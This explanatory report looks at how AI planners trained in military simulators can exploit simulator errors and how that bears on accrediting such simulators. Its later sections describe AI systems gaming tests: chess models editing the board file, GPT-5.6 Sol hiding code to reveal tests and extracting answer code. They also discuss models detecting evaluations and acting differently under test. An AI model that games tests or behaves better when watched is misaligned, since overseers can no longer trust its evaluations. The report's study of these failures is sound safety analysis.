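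A planner that only recommends a campaign probably falls outside the directive, since people still decide whether to adopt the plan and order any attack. The directive might apply if the software passed the targets it chose directly to weapons that could strike without another human decision. Agent Network could include both kinds of system, because it ranges from campaign planning to the kill chain. Officials would have to check what each agent is connected to and allowed to do.

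Leaving advisory software out of a weapons directive makes sense, but bad advice can also get people killed. A general who accepts the decoy plan sends 40 transports towards launchers that still work. He uses his judgment, but he relies on a wrong score. The requirement for human control lets him reject the plan without providing the evidence he needs to do so.

Whether the Department of Defense's acquisition tests apply to a planner depends partly on how the department obtains the software. The department's AI test manual covers systems bought through the defence acquisition system and some non-standard programmes, such as missile defence. A planner that became a formal acquisition programme could still be excluded from the manual because it used reinforcement learning or a language model. A prototype that a headquarters tries in an exercise may not yet be due for operational testing.

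Prototypes can also become permanent. In *All Players*, the Defense Innovation Unit tells bidders that a successful prototype may lead to a production contract without another competition. That contract could be much larger than the prototype contract. It would be safer to plan the simulator's accreditation during the prototype stage, when the developers can still change the design and record which data they used for training.

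### Can the department waive the checks?

The Department of War's 2026 strategy requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include certification and test and evaluation. It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks".

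The strategy does not mention accreditation of simulations. The accreditation instruction is departmental policy, so the board could probably waive at least some of its requirements for an AI project. It could not waive the law that prevents simulation alone from counting as an operational test. That law would offer little protection if a staff used a planner without a formal operational test.

Delaying accreditation also causes problems. The F-35 simulator received accreditation nearly six years after its original deadline, and a language model would be badly out of date after that long. A commander might also reasonably use an imperfect planner if the alternative were a rushed plan that nobody had checked. Shorter checks for limited uses, such as rejecting plans that would run out of fuel, could save time.

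The strategy instead proposes learning through continuous field experiments, with feedback from users within days. This should work well for software that summarises documents or schedules lorries, because users soon find out when it is wrong. A headquarters can also report quickly that a campaign planner is hard to use or that its plan omits a port. But developers would still depend on the simulator to assess whether the campaign would have succeeded, because the headquarters could not tell them that.

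## Why does a planner that searches hard find the simulator's errors?

A planner keeps the plan with the highest simulated score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, so a search for high scores turns up simulator errors along with good plans. This happens even when the planner has no information about the simulator's flaws, and even when the simulator is right on average.

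### The optimizer's curse

This effect gets its name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper showed that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. In its simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

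Real plans differ in value. In a hypothetical version of the strait crossing, the true values of the planner's possible plans average 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 5. The simulator scores each plan at its true value plus an error, and these errors average zero, also with a standard deviation of 5. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

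A simulated score is the sum of a true value and an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of ten plans scores about 60.9, which is 10.9 points above the mean. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of those 10.9 points are error, and the simulator overrates the chosen plan by about 5.4 points. The highest of 10,000 draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so with 10,000 plans the simulator overrates the chosen one by about 13.6 points.

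| Plans tried | Simulated score of the chosen plan | Its true value | Amount overrated | True value of the best plan tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 5.4 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 67.7 | 58.9 | 8.9 | 62.5 |
| 10,000 | 77.2 | 63.6 | 13.6 | 69.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 17.2 | 74.3 |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. More search raises the chosen plan's true value here from about 55 to 67, but it also makes the plan's score less trustworthy. A general who read only the score would expect 84 rather than 67.

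Running the chosen plan again would not reveal the problem, because its error is the same in every run.

Smith and Winkler's correction moves each high score towards what an analyst would have expected beforehand, and moves it further when the score is less reliable. In the invented example, someone who knew the spreads would halve each plan's lead over the average, which lowers 77 to about 64. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the plans' ranking.

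The correction can change the plans' ranking if the simulator is less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose a conventional plan scores 66 with a typical error of 2 points, while a decoy plan scores 75 with a typical error of 10. The correction lowers the conventional plan to about 64 and the decoy plan to 55. Applying it requires knowing that the decoy plan's score is less reliable.

### Rare, large errors

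Errors that follow a bell curve are seldom very large. But the false assumption that Red's launchers never move greatly inflates the scores of a few plans, while hardly affecting most.

Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers this flaw (again, an invented figure). If validators pick plans at random and compare each simulated run with what would really happen, the chance that they miss the flaw in n runs is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. With 1,000 runs, they miss it about 90% of the time. They need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

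If one plan in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the simulator, a planner that tries 100,000 plans will find about ten of them on average. Its chance of missing the flaw is less than one in 20,000.

The planner can run 100,000 simulations in a day or less on a fast simulator, but validators can't check 30,000 runs against reality. An expert who spent just five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours. When a run contains a decoy plan, the expert also has to notice that the launchers should have driven away.

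The figure of 30,000 applies to flaws that nobody thought to look for. Validators who suspected this flaw could find it in an afternoon by watching the film of Red's exercises.

Rare errors can also make extra search harmful. In a version of the 100-point example, the flaw adds 35 points to the few plans that trigger it, which are otherwise ordinary. A planner that tries 1,000 plans usually finds none of them and picks a plan that scores about 73 and is truly worth about 61. A planner that tries 100,000 plans finds several and picks the best of them, which scores about 96, compared with about 81 for the best unaffected plan. The chosen plan is truly worth only about 55, so searching a hundred times more plans raised the score by 23 points but led to a worse choice.

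This calculation treats the planner's attempts as random draws, but a planner that learns from its scores may reach the flaw much sooner. Suppose it adds one decoy boat to an ordinary plan, and three launchers fire at the boat. In the simulator, Blue's strikes then destroy an average of 2.4 of those launchers, so the score goes up a little. The planner keeps the boat and tries two, then five, and the score keeps rising. If a flaw appears only under one exact combination of choices, the score doesn't rise until the planner tries that combination, and a planner that has already settled on another kind of plan might never find it.

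### Errors that build up over a campaign

Small errors at each of a campaign's many steps can add up to a large error in the final score. The simulation lemma limits how large. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They showed that if a simulator's rewards and its probabilities of what happens next are nearly right for every action in every situation, then its predicted total reward for any policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) is close to the real total.

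Kearns and Singh used the lemma to design a learning program that treats a situation as known only after trying every available action there many times, which no armed force can do in a war.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form now in common use. Let V be the real total reward and V̂ the simulated one, with each step worth between 0 and 1. Then:

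|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

The discount factor γ sets how much less each step counts than the one before. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step. ε_T is the largest transition error, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next situation.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the rewards are correct and the transition error is 0.01, the lemma allows an error of 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, or about half that total. A transition error of 0.01 means that the simulator misplaces only half a percentage point of probability, because the sum counts that amount twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added.

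A bound of half the scale is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof counts a new share of misplaced probability at every step, even after the simulator has misplaced all there is. With a discount factor of 0.999, the formula gives a maximum error five times the whole scale. Lobel and Parr derive the exact worst case, about 33 points out of 100 in the example above. No proof can lower that figure, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from how developers train a simulator.

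An invented campaign shows how the worst case can arise. Blue has landed and earns one point for each day it holds the far shore. In the simulator, Blue can never lose the shore, but in reality it has a 0.5% chance each day of losing it for good. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the expected total is 100 points in the simulator and about 67 in reality.

A transition error can have a much larger effect in a longer operation. Lobel and Parr also give a version for a fixed number of steps without discounting. If the four-hour crossing has eight half-hour steps, a transition error of 0.01 can change the total by at most 1.7% of the maximum. Over a campaign of 100 daily steps, it can change the total by about 21%.

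*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates two forms that the error at each step can take. A response error is a wrong result for an action in the current situation, such as a simulated strike that destroys a launcher when the real strike would hit empty road. A state-displacement error arises because the simulated force is no longer in the same situation as the real one. After the decoy attack, simulated Blue plans its next move against 12 surviving launchers, but real Blue would be facing nearly 60. Even a perfect model of that next move would give the wrong score.

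Actual errors are often far smaller than the worst case. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture notes give an exact formula for the difference between real and simulated values. In this formula, an error about what happens next matters only if the possible next situations differ in value. If the simulator sends a transport to the northern beach when it would really reach the southern one, and both beaches are equally useful, the mistake doesn't change the plan's estimated value.

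Errors also matter less if Blue can recover from bad luck. For example, if Blue has a 10% chance each day of retaking the shore after losing it, the simulator's error falls from 33 points to about 4. Mistakes can also cancel out, and mistakes about situations that a plan never reaches don't affect its score.

For these reasons, the worst case poorly predicts the error in a typical plan, where errors mostly cancel. It is more relevant to the plan that a planner chooses, because a search for the highest score favours plans in which nearly all the errors raise the score.

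### Simulation optimization bias

Engineers who train robots in simulators have tried to measure how much the search inflates the score. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this inflation "simulation optimization bias". In their method, engineers who are unsure of some settings, such as a robot's weight or the friction in its joints, draw several versions of the simulator at random, each with different settings, and train on all of them.

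For n versions, the definition is:

bias = E[max over policies of the average score on n drawn versions] − max over policies of E[score on a random version]

E is the average over all possible draws. The bias is never negative, because the policy that is best over all versions is available in every draw, and the highest score in a draw is therefore at least as high as that policy's score in the same draw.

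Suppose the strait simulator has only two possible versions, and they are equally likely. In one the launchers stay put, and in the other they drive away. The decoy plan lands 38 transports if they stay and 10 if they leave, an average of 24. A cautious plan lands 28 in both versions, so it is better on average.

A planner that trains on one randomly drawn version picks the decoy plan half the time. Its top score averages 33, so the bias is 33 − 28 = 5 transports. With two versions, the planner picks the decoy plan only if the launchers don't move in either, so the bias falls to 2.5. With ten versions, the bias is about 0.5.

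In a real problem nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require averaging over every possible version. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much better other policies could do than the one they have trained. They train a candidate policy on one set of versions and several rivals on fresh sets, then compare each rival with the candidate on the versions used to train that rival. If the rivals do much better, the candidate was fitted too closely to its own set, and they train a new one on more versions.

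They tried this on two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single version of the simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in every pole trial and in 38 of 40 ball trials. Policies trained on many versions worked in most of the real trials.

Muratore and colleagues acknowledge a serious limit of the estimate, which is that it assumes the real system lies within the range of versions that the engineers draw from. If launchers never move in any version of the strait simulator, the candidate and its rivals will all use decoys and do equally well. The estimated bias will be close to zero, and the plan will still fail. The method can therefore measure how closely a plan is fitted to settings that engineers know are uncertain, but it can't detect a false assumption that all the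 versions share.

The estimate also depends on good rivals. If training produces only weak ones, a badly fitted candidate can look better than it is.

### What follows for accreditation

A simulator that matches reality on average over the conditions validators tested can still be wrong by any amount about the plan a planner picks.

The rare flaw adds 35 points to one plan in 10,000, so it raises the average score by 0.0035 points. The simulator's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, so validators would need about two million comparisons before the flaw's effect on the average even matched the chance variation in that average. But the plan that a planner picks after 100,000 attempts scores about 40 points too high.

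Limiting the simulator to its validated region does not solve this if officials describe the region only by outside conditions. Suppose the validators covered 40 to 80 launchers, day and night, in calm and rough seas. An attack on 60 launchers at noon in calm weather is well inside that region, with or without decoy boats. The decoy plan goes beyond the evidence because of Blue's own behaviour, so officials would also have to specify which kinds of plan the validators compared with reality.

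*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma, for simulators trained on data. In this version, the limit on the error depends partly on how well the simulator fits the data and partly on how far the policy under test departs from the policy that produced the data. If all the data come from exercises in which Blue's staff sent transports in small groups, the data support the scores of similar plans much better than the score of a decoy plan.

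As a planner trains, its policy keeps changing and usually moves further from what staffs have done before. Validation evidence that was sufficient for its early plans may not cover its later ones, even though the simulator's code has not changed. An accreditation record that names the simulator's version but not the planner's would not show this.

A limit on the error in every plan's score would also limit how much worse the chosen plan could be than the best one. If officials knew that no score was wrong by more than 3 points, the chosen plan could be at most 6 points worse than the best, because the simulator could overrate the chosen plan by 3 and underrate the best by 3. Lobel and Parr use this argument, and so does *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*. Nobody is likely to establish such a limit for every plan in a campaign model, so evidence about the plans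 a planner picks is valuable.

### When the ranking survives

None of this means that every simulator misleads every planner. Several kinds of error leave the order of the plans largely intact.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the real differences between options are large compared with the errors in their estimates. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options. When the true values are equal, the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average excess falls to 0.07 standard deviations, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98% of the time.

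These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The figures they first published were too low for all but the equal case, because their simulation contained an error. For options one standard deviation apart, they had published a disappointment of 0.22 instead of the correct 0.54.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared ways of estimating how good the best of several treatments in an experiment really is. Using the winner's measured result without adjustment worked best when the treatments differed greatly, but when they were similar, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure it with another. A planner often chooses between similar plans, especially late in a search, when it makes small changes to a plan that already scores well.

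The ranking can also stay mostly correct if most of the simulator's error is common to all plans. Suppose the error in the 100-point example still has a standard deviation of 5, but all plans share four-fifths of its variance. The plan chosen from 10,000 is then truly worth about 67.6, less than 2 points below the best plan tried. When the errors are independent, the chosen plan is worth 63.6.

Similar plans are also likely to have similar errors, so 10,000 slight variations on one plan give the planner fewer chances to find a lucky error than 10,000 unrelated plans would. The table above therefore overstates the problem for a planner that makes only small changes.

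If the error is smooth, meaning it changes gradually from one plan to the next, validators can learn a lot about the plans between the few they test. Suppose the error changes by at most 1 point when Blue sails ten minutes earlier or later. If validators test departure times an hour apart, every time in between is within 30 minutes of a tested one, so its error is within 3 points of the error at that tested time.

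But this works only for the features that validators vary. Even if the error in the decoy plan grows smoothly with the number of decoy boats, validators who never include a decoy boat won't see it grow.

A simulator of the strait probably contains both harmless and harmful errors. If it makes all ships a little too fast, most plans benefit by a similar amount, so the planner gains little by finding the error. An error in how Red's crews respond to an attack is more dangerous because its effect depends on Blue's actions, and the planner can keep changing those until the simulated crews respond in the way that helps Blue most.

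## What exploits of simulators have been observed?

No public report describes an AI campaign planner that won because of a simulator error. The known cases come from simulated dogfights, wargames, laboratory experiments and software tests. The clearest exploits happened in toy simulations unrelated to war. In the military cases, people still disagree about whether there was an exploit.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

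In August 2020, DARPA held the final of a contest between AI pilots flying simulated F-16 fighters. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, won. Its agent, Falco, beat the agents of seven other companies and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

Falco turned hard towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on shots. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, the DARPA manager quoted in Aviation Week's *DARPA*, said both sides routinely broke these limits.

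Breaking a training rule is not in itself a simulator exploit, because the rules exist to prevent accidents in peacetime and would not apply in a real fight. The human pilot, whose call sign is Banger, said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots for him in combat. He also thought that years of obeying the rules had made him reluctant to fly that close, and that Falco took advantage of this. If so, part of Falco's success came from a real weakness in how pilots train.

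The stronger reason for doubt is that the simulator gave Falco the exact position and movement of both aircraft at every moment, which no real sensor can do. An aircraft also did damage by keeping its opponent inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, rather than by firing a simulated gun.

Such a cone is only about 52 feet across at its far end, so a sensor that placed the opponent 30 feet to one side of its true position could make Falco miss at that range. If both aircraft flew at 400 knots, they would cover the last 3,000 feet between them in about 2.2 seconds, leaving little time to correct the aim. The trials could not show whether Falco's head-on attack would work with real sensors and a real gun.

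*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), another finalist's paper on its own agent, calls the simulation environment "high-fidelity". That may be fair for the F-16's flight, since the environment modeled the aircraft's flight dynamics, but it would not be fair for the sensors or the gun. Falco's tactic depended on how the environment simulated flight, sensors and the gun.

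One simplification helped the human pilot, Banger, who could change his tactics between fights while the contest rules barred the agents from learning. In the fifth fight he descended to the minimum permitted altitude, because Heron's earlier agents had flown below it in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had since trained its agent, Falco, to correct that fault, and Falco stayed above the limit.

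Heron trained Falco against a league of 102 other agents, which differed in their scoring, controls and neural networks. This variety makes an agent better at handling unfamiliar opponents, but it does not test the simulator, because every opponent flies in the same simulator.

Javorsek speculated to The Next Web (2020) that Falco might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. He also said some of its behaviour in the fights was peculiar. Neither DARPA nor Heron seems to have published a test that would settle the question. A simple one would be to add realistic errors to the positions Falco received and see how often it still won.

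### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA later tested AI pilots in a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The tests were part of its Air Combat Evolution programme, of which AlphaDogfight was the forerunner. The first flights took place over several days in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

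DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. That September, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to DARPA's *ACE*, these were the first such tests in the air, and the flights continued in 2024. Officials did not disclose who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

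The 100,000 lines cannot be used to measure how wrong the simulator was, because the public accounts do not separate corrections of simulator errors from safety limits, new functions and ordinary repairs. The accounts do show that a long period of live work followed a good simulated result, even for a problem as well understood as the flight of an F-16.

An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the agents after training them in simulation, to check the difference between the simulator and live flight. The X-62A's safety system lets the team fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours.

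A campaign planner has no equivalent of the X-62A test aircraft, because nobody can refight a war to check a correction. Its developers could test parts of a plan in an exercise, such as loading the transports or finding the launchers, but the exercise would not test Red's response to the whole plan.

Other public reports of exploits by reinforcement learning in military simulators appear to be scarce, but this is only weak evidence that exploits are rare. Developers who find an exploit usually fix it without reporting it, since a paper about a successful agent has little room for earlier versions that won by exploiting the simulator. Some of the simulators are also secret, and exploits that nobody recognises are recorded as successes.

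### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko, a much older program, searched the rules of a wargame for winning fleet designs. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed it to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for finding more of them. In 1981 he applied it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of starships and then fights the other players' fleets.

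Eurisko simulated a great many battles, and Lenat regularly reviewed the results and discarded the unpromising ones. Together they produced a fleet made up mostly of slow ships with many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship that the rules made almost impossible to hit. Lenat entered the fleet in the national tournament and won.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again. Among other tactics, his new fleet destroyed its own damaged ships. The rules made a fleet's agility depend on its slower members, so removing them made the surviving ships harder to hit. By most accounts, the organisers then said they would end the tournament if he entered a third time, and he stopped entering.

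Lenat later gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, so the machine did not work alone. He saw the odd designs and kept them because he wanted to win, which weakens the idea that a human reviewer will stop exploits.

He was right to keep them, because the tournament used the same rules as Eurisko's practice battles and the fleet only had to win under those rules. If a navy used a similar game to choose real ships, the same search would produce the same kind of fleet, and the navy would discover only later that crews object to being sacrificed to improve an average result. Like Eurisko, a planner that wins a wargame run on its own training simulator has been tested only under the rules it trained on.

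### Millennium Challenge 2002

A human commander won the most famous disputed victory in a military simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led Red against Blue, which represented American forces, in Millennium Challenge 2002. The American experiment ran in July and August of that year and was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), it was the most ambitious and costly military simulation the United States had held.

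Red struck first, with missiles launched from the air, from land and from vessels that included commercial ships. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Red beat the simulated American (Blue) battle group in ten minutes. The usual count is 16 ships sunk. The organisers then restored Blue's fleet and continued the exercise.

Van Riper attributed the attack's success to ordinary military reasons in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report that the government released in part in 2024. Blue had issued an ultimatum with a deadline, so he knew roughly when it would attack. His forces sent their most sensitive messages by courier and used signal lights at airfields, so Blue's technology for intercepting radio messages was of little use. Blue had also noted in a mid-July intelligence summary that Red seemed to be training to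 hit a valuable American ship with missiles from several directions at almost the same time.

General William Kernan, whose command ran the experiment, described two faults in the simulation in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The first was that the software moved the simulated fleet from beyond the horizon to just off Red's shore when it matched the simulated ships' positions to those of real ships. The real ships were taking part in a landing exercise and had to stay in narrow training lanes close to the American coast. Kernan said Red attacked at about the time the simulated fleet moved.

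The second fault involved the ships' defences. The Navy's model was designed for war on the open sea, with no civilians nearby. In the crowded Gulf, the simulated ships began shooting at commercial traffic, so the staff switched off that part of the model. Kernan accepted that this might explain why Red's cruise missiles did so well, but he had not yet investigated it.

Van Riper's report mentions another fault, which seems to be separate. Because of how the simulations were connected, one type of Blue missile could not shoot down missiles that Red launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer therefore reassessed the battle without any hits from Red's air-launched missiles. Only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, changed from lost to saved.

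This is good evidence that the fault with air-launched missiles did not decide the battle. It is not evidence about the two faults Kernan described, because the reassessment left the ships where they were and still counted hits by missiles launched from land and sea. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the fleet over the horizon and its defences working.

Some of the artificial conditions also favoured Blue:

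| Artificial condition | Side it helped | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated fleet jumped close to Red's shore | Red | Kernan |
| The staff switched off the ships' self-defence models | Red | Kernan |
| One type of Blue missile could not stop air-launched missiles | Red | Van Riper |
| Red could not attack Blue's forces as they arrived in the region | Blue | Van Riper |
| Blue fired 67 more interceptors than it could have had, even with early deliveries | Blue | Van Riper |

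*Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, argues that Van Riper exploited the artificial starting conditions and had no basis for claiming a victory. But its author also reports that the 752-page official account does not name the simulation faults as the cause of the fleet's loss, and admits that he can't tell which version is true.

Van Riper may not have known he was benefiting from an error. He wrote that filters removed Blue's true positions from his workstations and that he had no access to Blue's data. A commander in that situation sees an enemy fleet within reach and attacks it. An AI planner can also benefit from a fault without knowing about it.

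The idea of a surprise attack from several directions was probably sound, but the number of ships the attack sank is probably worthless as a forecast.

The organisers came close to the second mistake. Their control group ruled that only four ships had been destroyed. According to Van Riper, it based its numbers on the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on. There were practical reasons to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting and the transport aircraft for the landing were available for only 36 hours. But Van Riper says that from 29 July the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces in his place, and that the results became increasingly scripted. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance.

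An accreditation official could face the same problem in the strait. A planner proposes the decoy boats, the simulator shows a great success, and experienced officers object that nobody fights that way. Their objection is some evidence of an exploit, but they would say the same about a new idea. To find out which it is, someone has to identify what the success depends on, correct any fault in the simulator and run the battle again.

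### The drone that did not kill its operator

One widely repeated military example is a simulated test that never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary of his talk, an AI drone in the simulation earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed its human operator when the operator refused permission for some strikes. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

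Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied that the test had taken place. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and he may be right, but the story is evidence only of his opinion.

The imaginary drone would also illustrate a different problem from the decoy boats, because its simulator could be perfectly accurate. The mistake is in the scoring, which gives points for destroying missile sites and at first deducts none for the operator's death. Validators could therefore compare the simulator with live data, find no fault, and miss the danger.

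### Evidence from outside the military

The best collection of real exploits comes from digital evolution, in which software randomly changes a population of designs, keeps those with the highest scores and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers accounts from researchers whose programs found unexpected solutions.

In one case, evolved controllers for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable exploited an overflow error in the simulator. They applied a force too large for the program to store, so the value rolled over to zero. The controllers seemed almost perfect because the simulator recorded gentle landings with hardly any force, even for heavy aircraft, but the actual force would have torn a real aircraft apart. Verification could have caught this arithmetic error, but only if a tester had thought to try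 extremely large forces.

Other programs exploited the way a simulator calculates movement. A simulator moves objects forward in small time steps, and each step introduces a tiny error. Some simulated swimming creatures evolved movements that accumulated these errors and gave them free energy.

The same catalogue includes strange solutions that were sound. Researchers asked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible, and expected that some contact would always be needed. The program found a way to avoid it entirely by turning the robot over so that it walked on its elbows. A reviewer who rejected every surprising design would have rejected this one along with the aircraft brake.

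The catalogue shows that exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but not how often, because researchers contributed the stories they found memorable and nobody counted the searches in which nothing odd happened.

Exploits also appear when two sides learn against each other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb in over a ramp. Late in training, the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and still push themselves along, because the simulator did not require agents to be on the floor to move. They rode boxes across the playing area and over the shelter walls.

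The hiders then learned to lock every box in place before the seekers could use it, which made the exploit useless but left the error in the simulator. In the strait, a learning Red commander might similarly learn to hold fire when decoys appear. The decoy plan would stop scoring well, and testers might conclude that the problem was gone, even though the simulated launchers still could not drive away. Giving the planner a clever opponent makes some exploits ineffective, but both sides are still adapting to the same inaccurate simulation.

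A language model can cheat more directly if it has access to the computer that runs the test. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, told several models to win at chess against a very strong program. Some tried to win by altering the file that recorded the positions of the pieces.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of cheating

Cheating can make a test result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) described the model as the company's new flagship.

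METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

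| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same in all three cases. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

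METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect this rate, so a different test might produce more or less cheating. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

These were software tasks, and METR could detect the cheating partly because it could read the model's written reasoning. A planner that edits the file listing surviving transports would be cheating in the same way, and its testers could prevent much of this by keeping the planner off the computer that calculates the score. That separation would not stop a planner from proposing decoy boats. The plan is legal, goes through the proper channel and acts only against the simulated enemy, so a monitor would have no forbidden act to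 detect.

### What this supports about campaign planners

Evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning and language models have all produced exploits, some of them in simulators that were meant to be correct. These cases, together with the mathematics of searching for high scores, are good reason to expect that a planner that searches hard will find serious errors in a campaign simulator, if those errors reward plans it can find.

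The observed cases do not show how often an AI planner would exploit a campaign model or how much harm that would do. A campaign planner may have fewer chances to find an exploit than the programs in these experiments, because it is slower or chooses only from plans that officers have written. But a campaign model contains far more unvalidated assumptions than a game of hide-and-seek, and its mistakes are harder to see. A viewer can see on video that an agent is riding on a box, but a false assumption about when a Red brigade gives up may show only as a slightly early victory on day 19.

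A developer who claims that a planner does not exploit its simulator needs evidence about that planner and that simulator, because the scarcity of public military cases is not enough to support the claim.

### When the gaps reveal the test

Fidelity gaps can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Suppose a language model planning the crossing detects that the launchers never move, the weather reports repeat every six hours and port officials never make mistakes. It could reasonably infer that no real ships are at sea. If it then follows the rules of engagement more carefully than it would in a war, the test will overstate its wartime compliance.

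Models can already tell tests from real use fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have improved a great deal since then. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol.

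A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently because of it, and neither result shows a model doing so in a military simulator. The concern applies more to language models, whose training text describes tests and wars, than to search programs that only compare scores and have no representation of either.

METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, if a planner keeps every rule through a thousand simulated crossings, that is weaker evidence than it seems unless its testers can show that it could not tell the simulation from a real war.

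## What would a simulator need before it could be accredited for an AI planner?

To accredit a simulator for an AI planner, officials would need evidence about the plans the planner is likely to choose, as well as the usual evidence about typical conditions. Five methods could help supply it. Officials could name the planner in the simulator's intended use, and testers could search for exploits before approval. Testers could also check winning plans in a separate simulator, vary the assumptions they are unsure of, and run live tests of the few assumptions a winning plan depends on. Engineers have tried most of these methods on aircraft, cars, drones or games, which are all easier to check against reality than a military campaign.

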